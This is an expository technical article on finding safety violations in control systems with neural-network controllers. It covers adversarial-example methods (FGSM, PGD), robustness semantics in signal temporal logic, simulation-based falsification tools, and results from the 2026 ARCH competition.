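# Falsification and gradient-based attacks on closed-loop control systems with neural networks

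## Control loops, neural controllers and adversarial examples

A control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a device that steers it, called the controller. The plant might be a car, an aircraft or a steam condenser. The controller receives measurements of the plant and computes a command, the command changes the plant, and the next measurements reflect that change. Together, the plant and controller form a closed loop. In a growing number of machines, a neural network does some or all of the controller's work, and engineers need to find out whether such a machine can do something dangerous before it does so on a road or in the air.

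*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes falsification as a search for errors in a design. Given a simulator and a formal requirement, an algorithm looks for a starting state and an input signal that make the simulated system break the requirement. Gradient-based attacks use derivatives to speed up this search. They grew out of work on classifiers, mostly image classifiers, whose output doesn't affect the next image they receive. In a control loop, the network's output does affect its later inputs, and much of the subject follows from this difference.

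A car approaching a stop sign has all the parts of a control loop. The plant is the car, with its mass, tyres and brakes. Its state here is its speed and its distance from the stop line. The controller has only an observation of that distance, either a camera image or an estimate computed from one, and the observation can be wrong. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a downhill slope or a wet patch, that changes the car's motion without any command from the controller. A trajectory is the record of speed and distance from the moment the sign comes into view until the car stops or fails to stop.

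*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) simulates this situation. A detector looks for the sign in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections across frames, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a last stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. If the detector misses the sign at 40 metres, it gets more frames at 35 and 30 metres, in which the sign appears larger. A first detection at less than 15 metres comes too late.

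### Where the neural network sits

In the stop-sign car, the neural network handles perception by finding the sign, and conventional software does the rest. The tracker is a Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy measurements, and a classical feedback formula computes the braking command.

A network can also be the controller itself. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that uses one network for perception and another for control. The drone beat three human world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The first network picks out the racing gates in the camera image, and an estimator combines the result with a model of the drone to work out where the drone is and how it is moving. The second network, which has only three layers of 64 neurons, turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

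*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the car industry's move from separate modules to end-to-end systems, in which a single network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering angles and acceleration. Version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to actuator with one network, and several other manufacturers planned supervised systems of this type from 2026 onwards. The term "end-to-end" is used somewhat loosely. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) flies end to end from image to motor command, except that its policy starts from masks that a separate segmentation step has extracted from the image.

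The network's placement matters to a tester because it determines what "a small change to the input" means. The drone's control network takes a short list of physical quantities, so a small change is an error of a few centimetres or degrees. An end-to-end driving network takes a long list of pixel values, and a small change to all of them may be invisible to a person and correspond to no physical quantity.

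### The loop in equations

Most analyses cut time into steps. Write $x_t$ for the state of the plant at step $t$ and $u_t$ for the command. The loop is then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t + \delta_t).$$

The plant $f$ gives the next state from the present state, the command and an external input $w_t$. The controller $\pi$ computes the command from the state plus an error $\delta_t$, the observation perturbation. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses the same loop without $w$ and $\delta$. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) works in continuous time and lets the network have memory, so the state of the closed loop includes both the plant's state and the network's internal state. For a camera-based system, $\pi$ also includes the function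 that turns a physical state into an image, and the perturbation then applies to the pixels.

A tester can vary the starting state $x_0$, the external inputs $w_0, w_1, \dots$, or the perturbations $\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots$, and published papers differ considerably in which of these they vary. In a benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use as their running example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission always starts from rest. The search covers only the ten numbers that describe the throttle and brake signals over 50 seconds. Yaghoubi and Fainekos vary the flow of steam into a condenser, but only between 3.99 and 4.01.

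Starting states and external inputs act directly on the plant. If a tester finds a collision by varying them, it occurs with accurate sensors and under conditions that someone has declared admissible. An observation perturbation $\delta$ does not change the true state at the moment it occurs and can affect the plant only through the controller's command. It has no effect if the controller's output does not depend on the part of the observation that changed. A collision that occurs only when $\delta$ is nonzero requires a sensor that errs by that much or someone who tampers with it.

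### A system with one number

A system small enough to solve by hand makes the later arguments easier to check. Its state is a single number, the deviation from some desired value, and its controller is a simple proportional rule in place of a network:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k(x_t + \delta_t), \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon.$$

There is no external input. The gain $k$ sets the strength of the controller's correction, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed observation error.

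Without control, $k = 0$ and the state grows by a tenth at every step, so $x_t = 1.1^t x_0$. A deviation of 1 becomes about 2.6 after ten steps and 6.7 after twenty. With control and accurate observations, substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1.1 - k)\,x_t.$$

The state returns to zero from every starting point exactly when $|1.1 - k| < 1$, which means the gain $k$ must be between 0.1 and 2.1. At $k = 0.6$ the deviation halves at each step and is below a thousandth of its starting value after ten steps. At $k = 1.1$ it reaches zero in one step. At $k = 2$ the controller overshoots, so the state changes sign at each step while its magnitude shrinks by a tenth. Above 2.1 these swings grow, and below 0.1 the correction is too weak to keep the deviation from growing.

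With the perturbation included again, the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = (1.1 - k)x_t - k\delta_t$. A single observation error therefore moves the next state by at most $k\varepsilon$, which is 0.06 for $k = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### Adversarial examples for a single network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in the direction that most increases a network's error, so that the network gives a wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such inputs exist and gives a way to make them with little computation. The explanation starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input changes by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude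 of the weights, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.05$, the sum rises by 0.05 for a unit with 100 inputs and by 50 for a unit with 100,000. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, is

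$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the network's input, $\theta$ its weights, $y$ the correct answer and $J$ a loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each input number to increase the loss, and the attack moves each number a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9%, although people could still read the digits. On a large classifier of photographs, a step of 0.007 changed the label of a picture without visibly changing the picture.

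In the one-number system, the derivative of the command with respect to the perturbation is $-k$. An attacker who wants the largest possible command picks $\delta_t = -\varepsilon$, which raises the command by $k\varepsilon$. This result is exact because the rule is linear. The increase is modest because there is only one input, so the attacker can't add up effects across many inputs.

For a real network the gradient at $x$ is a good guide only near $x$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step attack was built for speed and does not aim at the smallest damaging change, and that taking several smaller steps works better. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version the standard one under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

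$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

$L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back to the nearest allowed point. If no input number may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection clips each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The index $i$ counts the updates to one input, not the time steps of a control loop, where an attacker has to choose a sequence of perturbations.

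Gradient ascent can stall at a poor local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, so it is only weak support for expecting similarly clustered losses when the loss depends on a plant running for hundreds of steps.

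Both attacks need the bound $\varepsilon$, a correct answer $y$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which anyone with the weights can compute by backpropagation. PGD also needs a step size and a fresh gradient at every iteration, so its computation grows with the number of steps and restarts. The correct answer is harder to define for a controller than for an image classifier, because whether a braking command is right depends on where the car is. Zero braking is sensible 40 metres from the sign but a serious error at 15. The plant $f$ appears in neither formula, so an attacker must separately specify which commands are harmful and when.

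### How much the tester knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, but has little or no other information. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Limited access makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. NIST lists black-box methods that estimate gradients from queries or do without them, and an attacker can also craft an adversarial example on a different network and use it against the target.

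In a control loop, terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" also describe access to the plant, which often differs from access to the network. A manufacturer may have every weight of its own network but only a simulator of the vehicle, with no usable derivatives. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use "gray-box" to describe the whole loop. Their method requires linearisations of the closed loop, but not the plant's equations or the network's architecture. These linearisations are matrices that approximate how the loop's state responds to small changes near a given operating point. Simulink, the modelling software in which many engineers build such systems, can produce them.

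In the one-number system, a white-box tester knows both the 1.1 and $k$. A gray-box tester might receive the slope of the closed loop, $1.1 - k$, without knowing how much comes from the plant and how much from the controller. A black-box tester can measure the same slope by starting a run at $x_0 = 1$ with no perturbation and reading $x_1$, then calculate $k$ from a second run with a known $\delta_0$. Two runs are enough because the system is linear and has one state variable. With ten numbers to vary, estimating a single gradient this way takes eleven runs, and in a nonlinear system the estimate holds only near the point where it was made.

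### Why engineers search for failures

A proof that no admissible run is unsafe would make the search unnecessary. Such proofs exist for some small systems, but Schilling and Zimmermann showed that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a neural controller, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the plant just passes the command along as the next state, because a network that repeatedly receives its own output can imitate a general-purpose computer. Their result concerns runs of unlimited length. Limiting the length makes the question decidable for simple plants, but it can still be hard to compute. Even for one pass through a single network of the common ReLU type, deciding whether the output can fall in a given set is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

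Verification in practice has improved but is still well short of what a car or a large drone would need. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem, and most of their competition concerns networks outside any control loop. For closed loops, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran six tools on twelve standard test problems. The requirements appear to hold in eight of these problems, and the best tool proved them in six. No tool could certify a quadrotor with twelve state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four. Falsification needs only a working simulator and a requirement precise enough to check, but it can't guarantee that the requirement holds.

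## Stating a safety requirement as a number

A driver can follow the rule "The car must stop at the stop sign", but a program that checks thousands of simulated runs needs a more precise requirement. One car may halt half a metre past the line, another may roll through at walking pace, and a third may stop correctly and then creep forward. Someone has to decide where the car must be, what speed counts as stopped and how soon the car must reach that speed. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes how engineers collect such requirements in ordinary language and translate them by hand into a formal notation. Language models now help with the translation, but they make errors, so a person still has to check the result.

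### Signal temporal logic

Falsification tools commonly use signal temporal logic, or STL, a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Its smallest part is a predicate, an inequality about the signals at one moment, such as speed ≤ 120. Moving everything to one side gives the standard form $h(x(t)) \ge 0$, with $h = 120 - \text{speed}$ in this case. "Not", "and" and "or" combine predicates in the usual way, and "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B". Three further operators refer to time. Each has a window from $a$ to $b$, counted from the present moment:

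- Always, $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: the condition $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the window.
- Eventually, $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments in the window.
- Until, $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$: $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment in the window, and $\varphi_1$ holds from now up to that moment.

For the stop sign, let $d$ be the distance left to the line in metres, negative once the car has crossed it, and $v$ the speed in metres per second. One possible requirement is

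$$(d \ge 0)\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,10]}\;(v \le 0.1).$$

The car has to stay behind the line until it has practically stopped, which must happen within ten seconds. After that the formula allows any behavior, including driving on. An engineer who also wants the car to stand still for two seconds can replace the stopping condition with $\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}(v \le 0.1)$, because any formula can go inside another.

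### From a verdict to a margin

A formula of this kind is either true or false of a given trajectory, which is enough to recognise a counterexample but gives little help in finding one. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, illustrate this with the inequality $x \le c$. The yes-or-no answer is the same whether $x$ exceeds $c$ slightly or greatly. A search that uses only such answers can't measure whether its last change brought it closer to a violation.

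The robustness value replaces the verdict with a margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave the rules for computing it in a closely related logic, and Donzé and Maler restated them for STL. Write $\rho(\varphi, x, t)$ for the value of formula $\varphi$ on trajectory $x$ at time $t$. The rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0,\,x,\,t) &= h(x(t)),\\
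\rho(\neg\varphi,\,x,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,x,t),\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,x,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,x,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,x,t)\big),\\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,x,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,x,t'),\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,x,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,x,t'),\\
\rho(\varphi_1\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\varphi_2,\,x,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,x,t'),\ \min_{t''\in[t,t']}\rho(\varphi_1,x,t'')\Big).
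\end{aligned}
$$

A predicate's value is the amount by which it holds. "And" takes the smaller of two values, because both parts must hold, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value in the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. For "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", each moment in the window is scored by the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s value at that moment and $\varphi_1$'s lowest value up to then, and the highest score is kept. A program computes these values from the innermost predicates outwards, and the value of the full formula at time 0 is the number for the whole run. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem, in which the search varies the starting state and inputs until that number drops below zero.

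Fainekos and Pappas proved that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive because the trajectory is then exactly on a boundary. They also proved that if a trajectory has value $r$ and another stays within $|r|$ of it at all times, either both satisfy the formula or both violate it. This result covers small deviations from one run, such as noise in the signal, but not runs of the same controller from a different starting state, where the trajectory may be quite different.

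The computed value can understate the true margin, so a low value does not always mean that a violation is near. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0 and is required to always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by 2 in either direction before breaking the requirement, but the rules give 1 because each of the two parts has a margin of only 1. For a satisfied formula built only from simple predicates, "and" and "always", the computed value equals the true margin.

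### A car that must stay at or below 120

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through the rules on their simulated car with an automatic transmission. The requirement is that the speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed}\le 120), \qquad \rho(\varphi,x,0) = 120-\max_{t\in[0,20]}\text{speed}(t).$$

Ten numbers define an input, and seven of them set the throttle, from 0 to 100, at evenly spaced times. Neither of the two runs below uses the brake. In one, the throttle is full at the first three times (about 0, 8 and 17 seconds) and zero at the other four. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the value is about +0.4 and the run satisfies the requirement. In the other, the throttle is full throughout. The speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the value is about −0.2 and the input is a counterexample.

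The first run also passes 120, but shortly after the window has closed. Its margins in speed and time are both small, but the robustness value measures only the margin in speed. Donzé and Maler show this with several signals that must all become positive before a deadline. One is positive for most of the window and another rises just in time. Both get the same value because they have the same peak, although a slight delay would make the late one fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far the moments when predicates turn true or false can shift before the verdict changes.

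The choice between ≤ and < can also matter. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools that uses this car and writes the requirement as speed < 120. A run that peaks at exactly 120 violates that requirement but satisfies speed ≤ 120, even though its value is zero under both.

### The critical time

The critical time is the moment that determines a trajectory's robustness value. In the speed example, it is when the speed is highest during the first 20 seconds, which is at 20 seconds in both runs. Raising the speed slightly at that moment lowers the robustness value by the same amount, but raising it slightly at 5 seconds, with the rest of the trace unchanged, has no effect.

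When one temporal operator sits inside another, the program has to follow the minimum or maximum inwards until it reaches a predicate. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show this with

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}\,(x \ge 0),$$

which requires that, from every moment in the first ten time units, $x$ be non-negative at some point between one and three units later. In their example the outer "always" is closest to failing at time 2. From there, the inner "eventually" covers times 3 to 5, and the largest value of $x$ in that stretch is 0.6, at time 3. The critical time is therefore 3. Time 2 is only where the inner window is anchored, and $x(2)$ isn't among the values that the inner window compares. When the authors lower the signal slightly at time 3, the robustness value falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

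The critical time is a moment in the output, so it doesn't directly show which input caused the trouble. A car's speed at 20 seconds depends on all the throttle input before then. A tester who knows when the speed peaked knows which moment to target, but still has to work out how to change the throttle.

### Why the value is hard to minimise

Suppose that the car's speed has two peaks inside the window, 118 at 8 seconds and 117 at 20 seconds. The value is 2, and raising the later peak to 117.9 leaves it at 2. Once the later peak passes 118, it determines the value, which then starts to change with inputs that previously had no effect on it. Taking minima and maxima produces such kinks wherever the critical time jumps, and the value can also have many local low points. Most falsification tools therefore use search methods that need no derivatives, though some researchers replace the minimum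 and maximum with smooth approximations.

Discrete signals cause a different problem. One requirement for the same car is that whenever it shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it stays there for 2.5 seconds. Gear takes only the values 1 to 4, so a margin computed from it jumps between a few numbers and stays constant across wide ranges of throttle and brake. Within those ranges, the search has no direction in which to reduce the margin, and it does little better than random guessing. This matters more when violations are rare. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that random sampling found a violation of the second-gear version of the requirement in all ten attempts, after about four simulations on average, but found a violation of the first-gear version in only one of ten.

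The units of the signals can also get in the way. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, take the requirement that for 30 seconds, whenever the engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the speed be above 20. Its value is

$$\min_{t\in[0,30]}\max\big(4000-\text{rpm}(t),\ \text{speed}(t)-20\big).$$

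At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 60, the two margins are 1,000 and 40, and the maximum is 1,000. Braking to a speed of 25 brings the car much closer to violating the speed condition, but the maximum is still 1,000 because the engine term masks the speed term. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour raises its threshold to 240,000 and makes the imbalance sixty times larger, although the requirement hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. They expect it to be common because most industrial requirements have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that response follows", which always contains an "or".

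The stop-sign formula has the same defect. Its speed condition, $v \le 0.1$, can hold by at most 0.1 unless the car is reversing. A car that stops 20 metres before the line and one that stops 2 metres before it both get a value of 0.1, so the value gives the search no indication that the second car is closer to failing.

Rescaling the signals to a similar size doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it changes which term decides the value and may hide the term that would best guide the search. Replacing the minimum and maximum with products and sums doesn't remove the problem either, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their method works on one part of the formula at a time. It treats the choice between the two parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying both and running more simulations on the one whose value has fallen by the larger fraction, which doesn't depend on units. For an "or",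 the method measures the chosen part only at moments when the other part is already false, so a negative result still violates the whole formula.

ForeSee, a later tool, extends that method from formulas with two parts to formulas with many nested parts. As Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe it, ForeSee measures a selected sequence of sub-formulas numerically and checks the rest only for truth or falsehood. Take the requirement that a car always have gear < 6 and speed < 130, where the car has only four gears. The gear condition can't fail, but its margin in top gear is 2, so under the ordinary rules the value of any run that reaches top gear stays at 2 until the speed passes 128. If ForeSee selects the speed condition instead, it only confirms that the gear condition is true and uses 130 minus the speed as the value, so every increase in top speed brings the value closer to a violation.

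ForeSee never compares margins in different units, and the sign of its result still correctly shows whether the requirement is met. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to find which sub-formulas to select. This method tries branches of a tree and returns more often to those that have given better results. The trials require simulations, and they bring no benefit when every part of the formula is equally hard to violate.

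### Errors in the requirement itself

A search can work correctly on a formula that doesn't express what its writer meant. One requirement that Khandait and colleagues list for the automatic car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, then the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. If a car reaches a speed of 40 within 4 seconds and its engine peaks at 4,500 rpm, the condition is false, so the whole statement is true. The robustness value is the larger of 1,500 (from the engine) and −5 (from the speed). This margin of 1,500 measures only how far the run was from meeting the condition.

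Logicians say that such a run satisfies the requirement vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) proposes an automatic check that rewrites the requirement as a formula that is true when the triggering condition fails. Any run that satisfies this formula has passed vacuously. One vacuous run is not a concern, since most drives include no emergency stop, but if every run in a search is vacuous, the search has not tested the response. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding from hardware design that about 20% of requirements pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the assumed environment. The rate may differ for control systems, but their requirements often have the same trigger-and-response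 form.

A requirement can also set the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place. In another of the competition's problems, five simulated cars follow one another, and the gap between two of them must reach at least 15 at some moment within every 30-second window. The two cars could touch and still satisfy the formula, as long as the gap opened up again in time. The steam condenser must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. A reading of 87.51 at second 31 is a violation even if it could do no damage, while a large surge at second 10 is not a violation. These formulas are adequate for comparing search tools, because every tool is tested on the same ones, but an engineer who wants to know whether the cars collide needs a different formula.

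A set of requirements can be impossible to meet together even when each sounds reasonable. *STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an irrigation controller. One requirement is that, for every moment in the first 100 time units, the water flow must reach 50 litres a minute at some point 10 to 40 units later. Another is that whenever the flow reaches 50, it must drop below 5 within 10 units and stay there for 30 more. Those 30 units of low flow fill an entire window in which the first requirement needs the flow to reach 50, so no flow can satisfy both. A falsification tool would report a counterexample on its first simulation, and engineers might look for a fault in the controller even though no redesign could help. The STLSAT program finds the contradiction in under a second and identifies the two requirements responsible. Zamponi and colleagues also found that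 an earlier checker, which two of them had helped to develop, sometimes accepted contradictory formulas.

A consistent formula may still differ from what the engineer intended, and a person has to read it correctly to find out. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested whether people, including experts in formal methods and people with no training in them, could use temporal-logic formulas to judge a system's behaviour. The results did not support the common belief that such formulas are easy to interpret, and the experts overestimated how easy the formulas were.

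## Falsification by repeated simulation

Minimising the robustness value is an optimisation problem over everything that the tester may vary. Write $\mathcal{M}(x_0, w)$ for the trajectory that the simulator returns for a starting state $x_0$ and an external input signal $w$. A falsification tool tries to solve

$$\min_{x_0 \in X_0,\; w \in W}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \mathcal{M}(x_0, w),\ 0\big),$$

where $X_0$ and $W$ are the sets of admissible starting states and inputs. The tool can stop at the first negative value, whether or not an even worse run exists.

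### From a signal to a list of numbers

A signal has a value at every instant, so a program can't search over all signals directly. Tools search a smaller family instead, in which a few control points fix the signal's values at set times and a rule fills in the rest. The simplest rule holds each value constant until the next control point. With $m$ equal pieces over a run of length $T$,

$$w_p(t) = p_j \quad \text{for}\quad \tfrac{(j-1)T}{m} \le t < \tfrac{jT}{m}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, m,$$

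and the search is now over the vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_m)$. Other rules draw a smooth curve through the points. For the car with the automatic transmission, seven throttle values and three brake values make each candidate a point in the box $[0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$.

The problems in the yearly ARCH competition vary widely in size. When the organisers fix the input format, a controller for a levitating magnet takes three numbers, a pacemaker takes five, and a chain of five cars takes forty. A collision-avoidance system for an F-16 fighter has no input signal, and the search covers only three starting angles.

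The number of control points affects how hard the search is, as the one-number system shows. With a gain of 0.6, accurate observations and an added external input $w_t$ between -0.1 and 0.1, the system becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$. Starting from zero, the state must stay at or below 0.18 for 20 steps. If one control point sets a constant input $w$ for the whole run, the state settles at $2w$, and any input above 0.09 violates the requirement. Such inputs make up 5% of the range, so random guessing needs about 20 runs on average. If every step has its own control point, a violation requires several inputs in a row near the maximum, which happens in fewer than one random run in a thousand.

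Using too few control points can exclude every input that violates a requirement. For example, no constant input can push this state above 0.15 and later below −0.15, so if a requirement forbids that swing, a search limited to constant inputs will miss every violation.

### The loop

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) give the basic algorithm in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. It proposes an input, simulates the system, computes the robustness value and stores the input with that value. It repeats these steps until a value is negative or the simulation budget runs out. Each new input may depend on all the stored pairs.

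To test the car's speed limit of 120, the tool starts each pass with ten numbers and turns them into throttle and brake signals. It then runs the model for 50 seconds and computes the robustness value. If the value is 15, for example, the tool records it with the ten numbers and proposes another ten. The search is black-box because it uses only the car model's inputs and outputs.

Simulation usually takes most of the computing time in falsification. A single run of some industrial models takes hours, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations each one needs.

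### Choosing the next input

The methods differ mainly in what information they keep from earlier runs. Random sampling keeps none and draws each number uniformly from its range. If a fraction $q$ of all inputs violates the requirement, the chance that $n$ runs all fail to find a violation is $(1-q)^n$. With 1,500 runs, that chance is about 5% if one input in 500 violates the requirement and 86% if one in 10,000 does.

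Simulated annealing keeps a current input and changes it a little at a time. It accepts every change that lowers the robustness value and some that raise it, but fewer of these as the run goes on. Accepting increases early on helps the search escape poor local minima. The competition tool ATheNA uses this method with a score that is part automatic and part handwritten. For the speed limit, the handwritten part rewards a high throttle and a low brake and makes up 60% of the score. For the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, where the robustness value changes in jumps, ATheNA's developers gave the automatic part no weight.

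Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untested input, with an uncertainty, and the method next tests an input where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. ConBO-LS, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, starts with 100 samples and works on all of a system's requirements at once, dropping each requirement when it finds a violation. Part-X, another method in the toolbox, also puts confidence bounds on the share of inputs that violate a requirement.

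Some tools replace the simulator with a surrogate model for most of the search. ARIsTEO runs the real model once and fits a linear formula that predicts each output from recent outputs and inputs. It searches this formula, which is quick to evaluate, for a violation and then tries the resulting input on the real model. If the real model shows no violation, ARIsTEO uses the new run to refit the formula. FlexiFal's competition entry uses a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the input, and looks for a branch where the prediction is negative or close to zero. A second version, NNFal, uses a neural network as the surrogate so that it can apply gradient attacks.

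FReaK also uses a surrogate, but relies on it more. According to Khandait (2025) in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, the tool uses Koopman linearisation to approximate the nonlinear system by a linear one with extra variables. It computes the set of states that the linear model can reach and encodes the requirement as constraints for an optimisation solver. The solver returns the least robust trajectory within that set, and FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real system. If the run satisfies the requirement, FReaK retrains the surrogate with the new data. If a linear model fits the system reasonably well, a few runs chosen this way can replace hundreds chosen blindly.

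FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine using only a few input values, such as throttle at 0, 50 or 100, and outputs sorted into ranges. Software for checking finite-state machines then looks for an input sequence that breaks the requirement. The same machine can be used for several requirements, but it ignores some of what happens between sampling times.

ForeSee combines a tree search over sub-formulas with a numerical optimiser, CMA-ES. Once ForeSee has selected a part of the requirement, CMA-ES samples a set of inputs, keeps the best, and moves and reshapes its sampling distribution around them.

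All these methods choose a complete input before the run begins. With reinforcement learning, an agent can choose the input step by step while it watches the system respond. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered requirements of the form "always $\varphi$" and gave the agent the reward

$$r_i = e^{-\rho_i} - 1$$

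at step $i$, where $\rho_i$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ at that step. The reward is negative while the condition holds and grows quickly once it fails. In tests on the automatic car, each method had twenty attempts of up to 200 simulations. One of the two learning algorithms broke a speed limit every time, with a median of 63 simulations, while simulated annealing never did. On one of the gear requirements, the same algorithm succeeded in only 10% of attempts, against 85% for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best inputs so far. Akazaki and colleagues noted that their algorithm tended to choose extreme inputs, which break speed limits but not that gear requirement.

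CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, analyses the partial trajectory after each step and bases the reward on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. The worst margin so far is a poor reward for an "always" requirement because it can stay the same over many steps. If the car has already reached 110, for example, the worst margin stays at 10 until the speed exceeds 110, whatever the agent does in between. CRLFal uses one network to propose the next input from the current state and a second to estimate the total future reward.

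Generative models offer another approach. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2023) train such a model to produce counterexamples directly. GLLMPro, a 2026 entry that Porres helped to build, instead prompts the language model GPT-5 for candidates. The prompt contains the requirement, the signals' names and ranges, and the scores of earlier tests. A filter discards malformed, duplicate and out-of-range proposals before they reach the simulator, so they don't count towards the budget.

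### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the falsification category of the 2026 ARCH competition: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. Khandait and colleagues asked each team to try to falsify every requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Teams ran the tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found. A separate program checked that each input was within the allowed ranges and broke the requirement.

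The check found some discrepancies. Some of FalCAuN's counterexamples failed because the tool had ignored the behaviour between sampling times. In another case, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs met this limit, but rounding in the exported file raised them to exactly 61.2, and the checking program correctly rejected the file. The program could not yet handle the F-16 or a set of synthetic problems, so those results rest on the teams' own reports.

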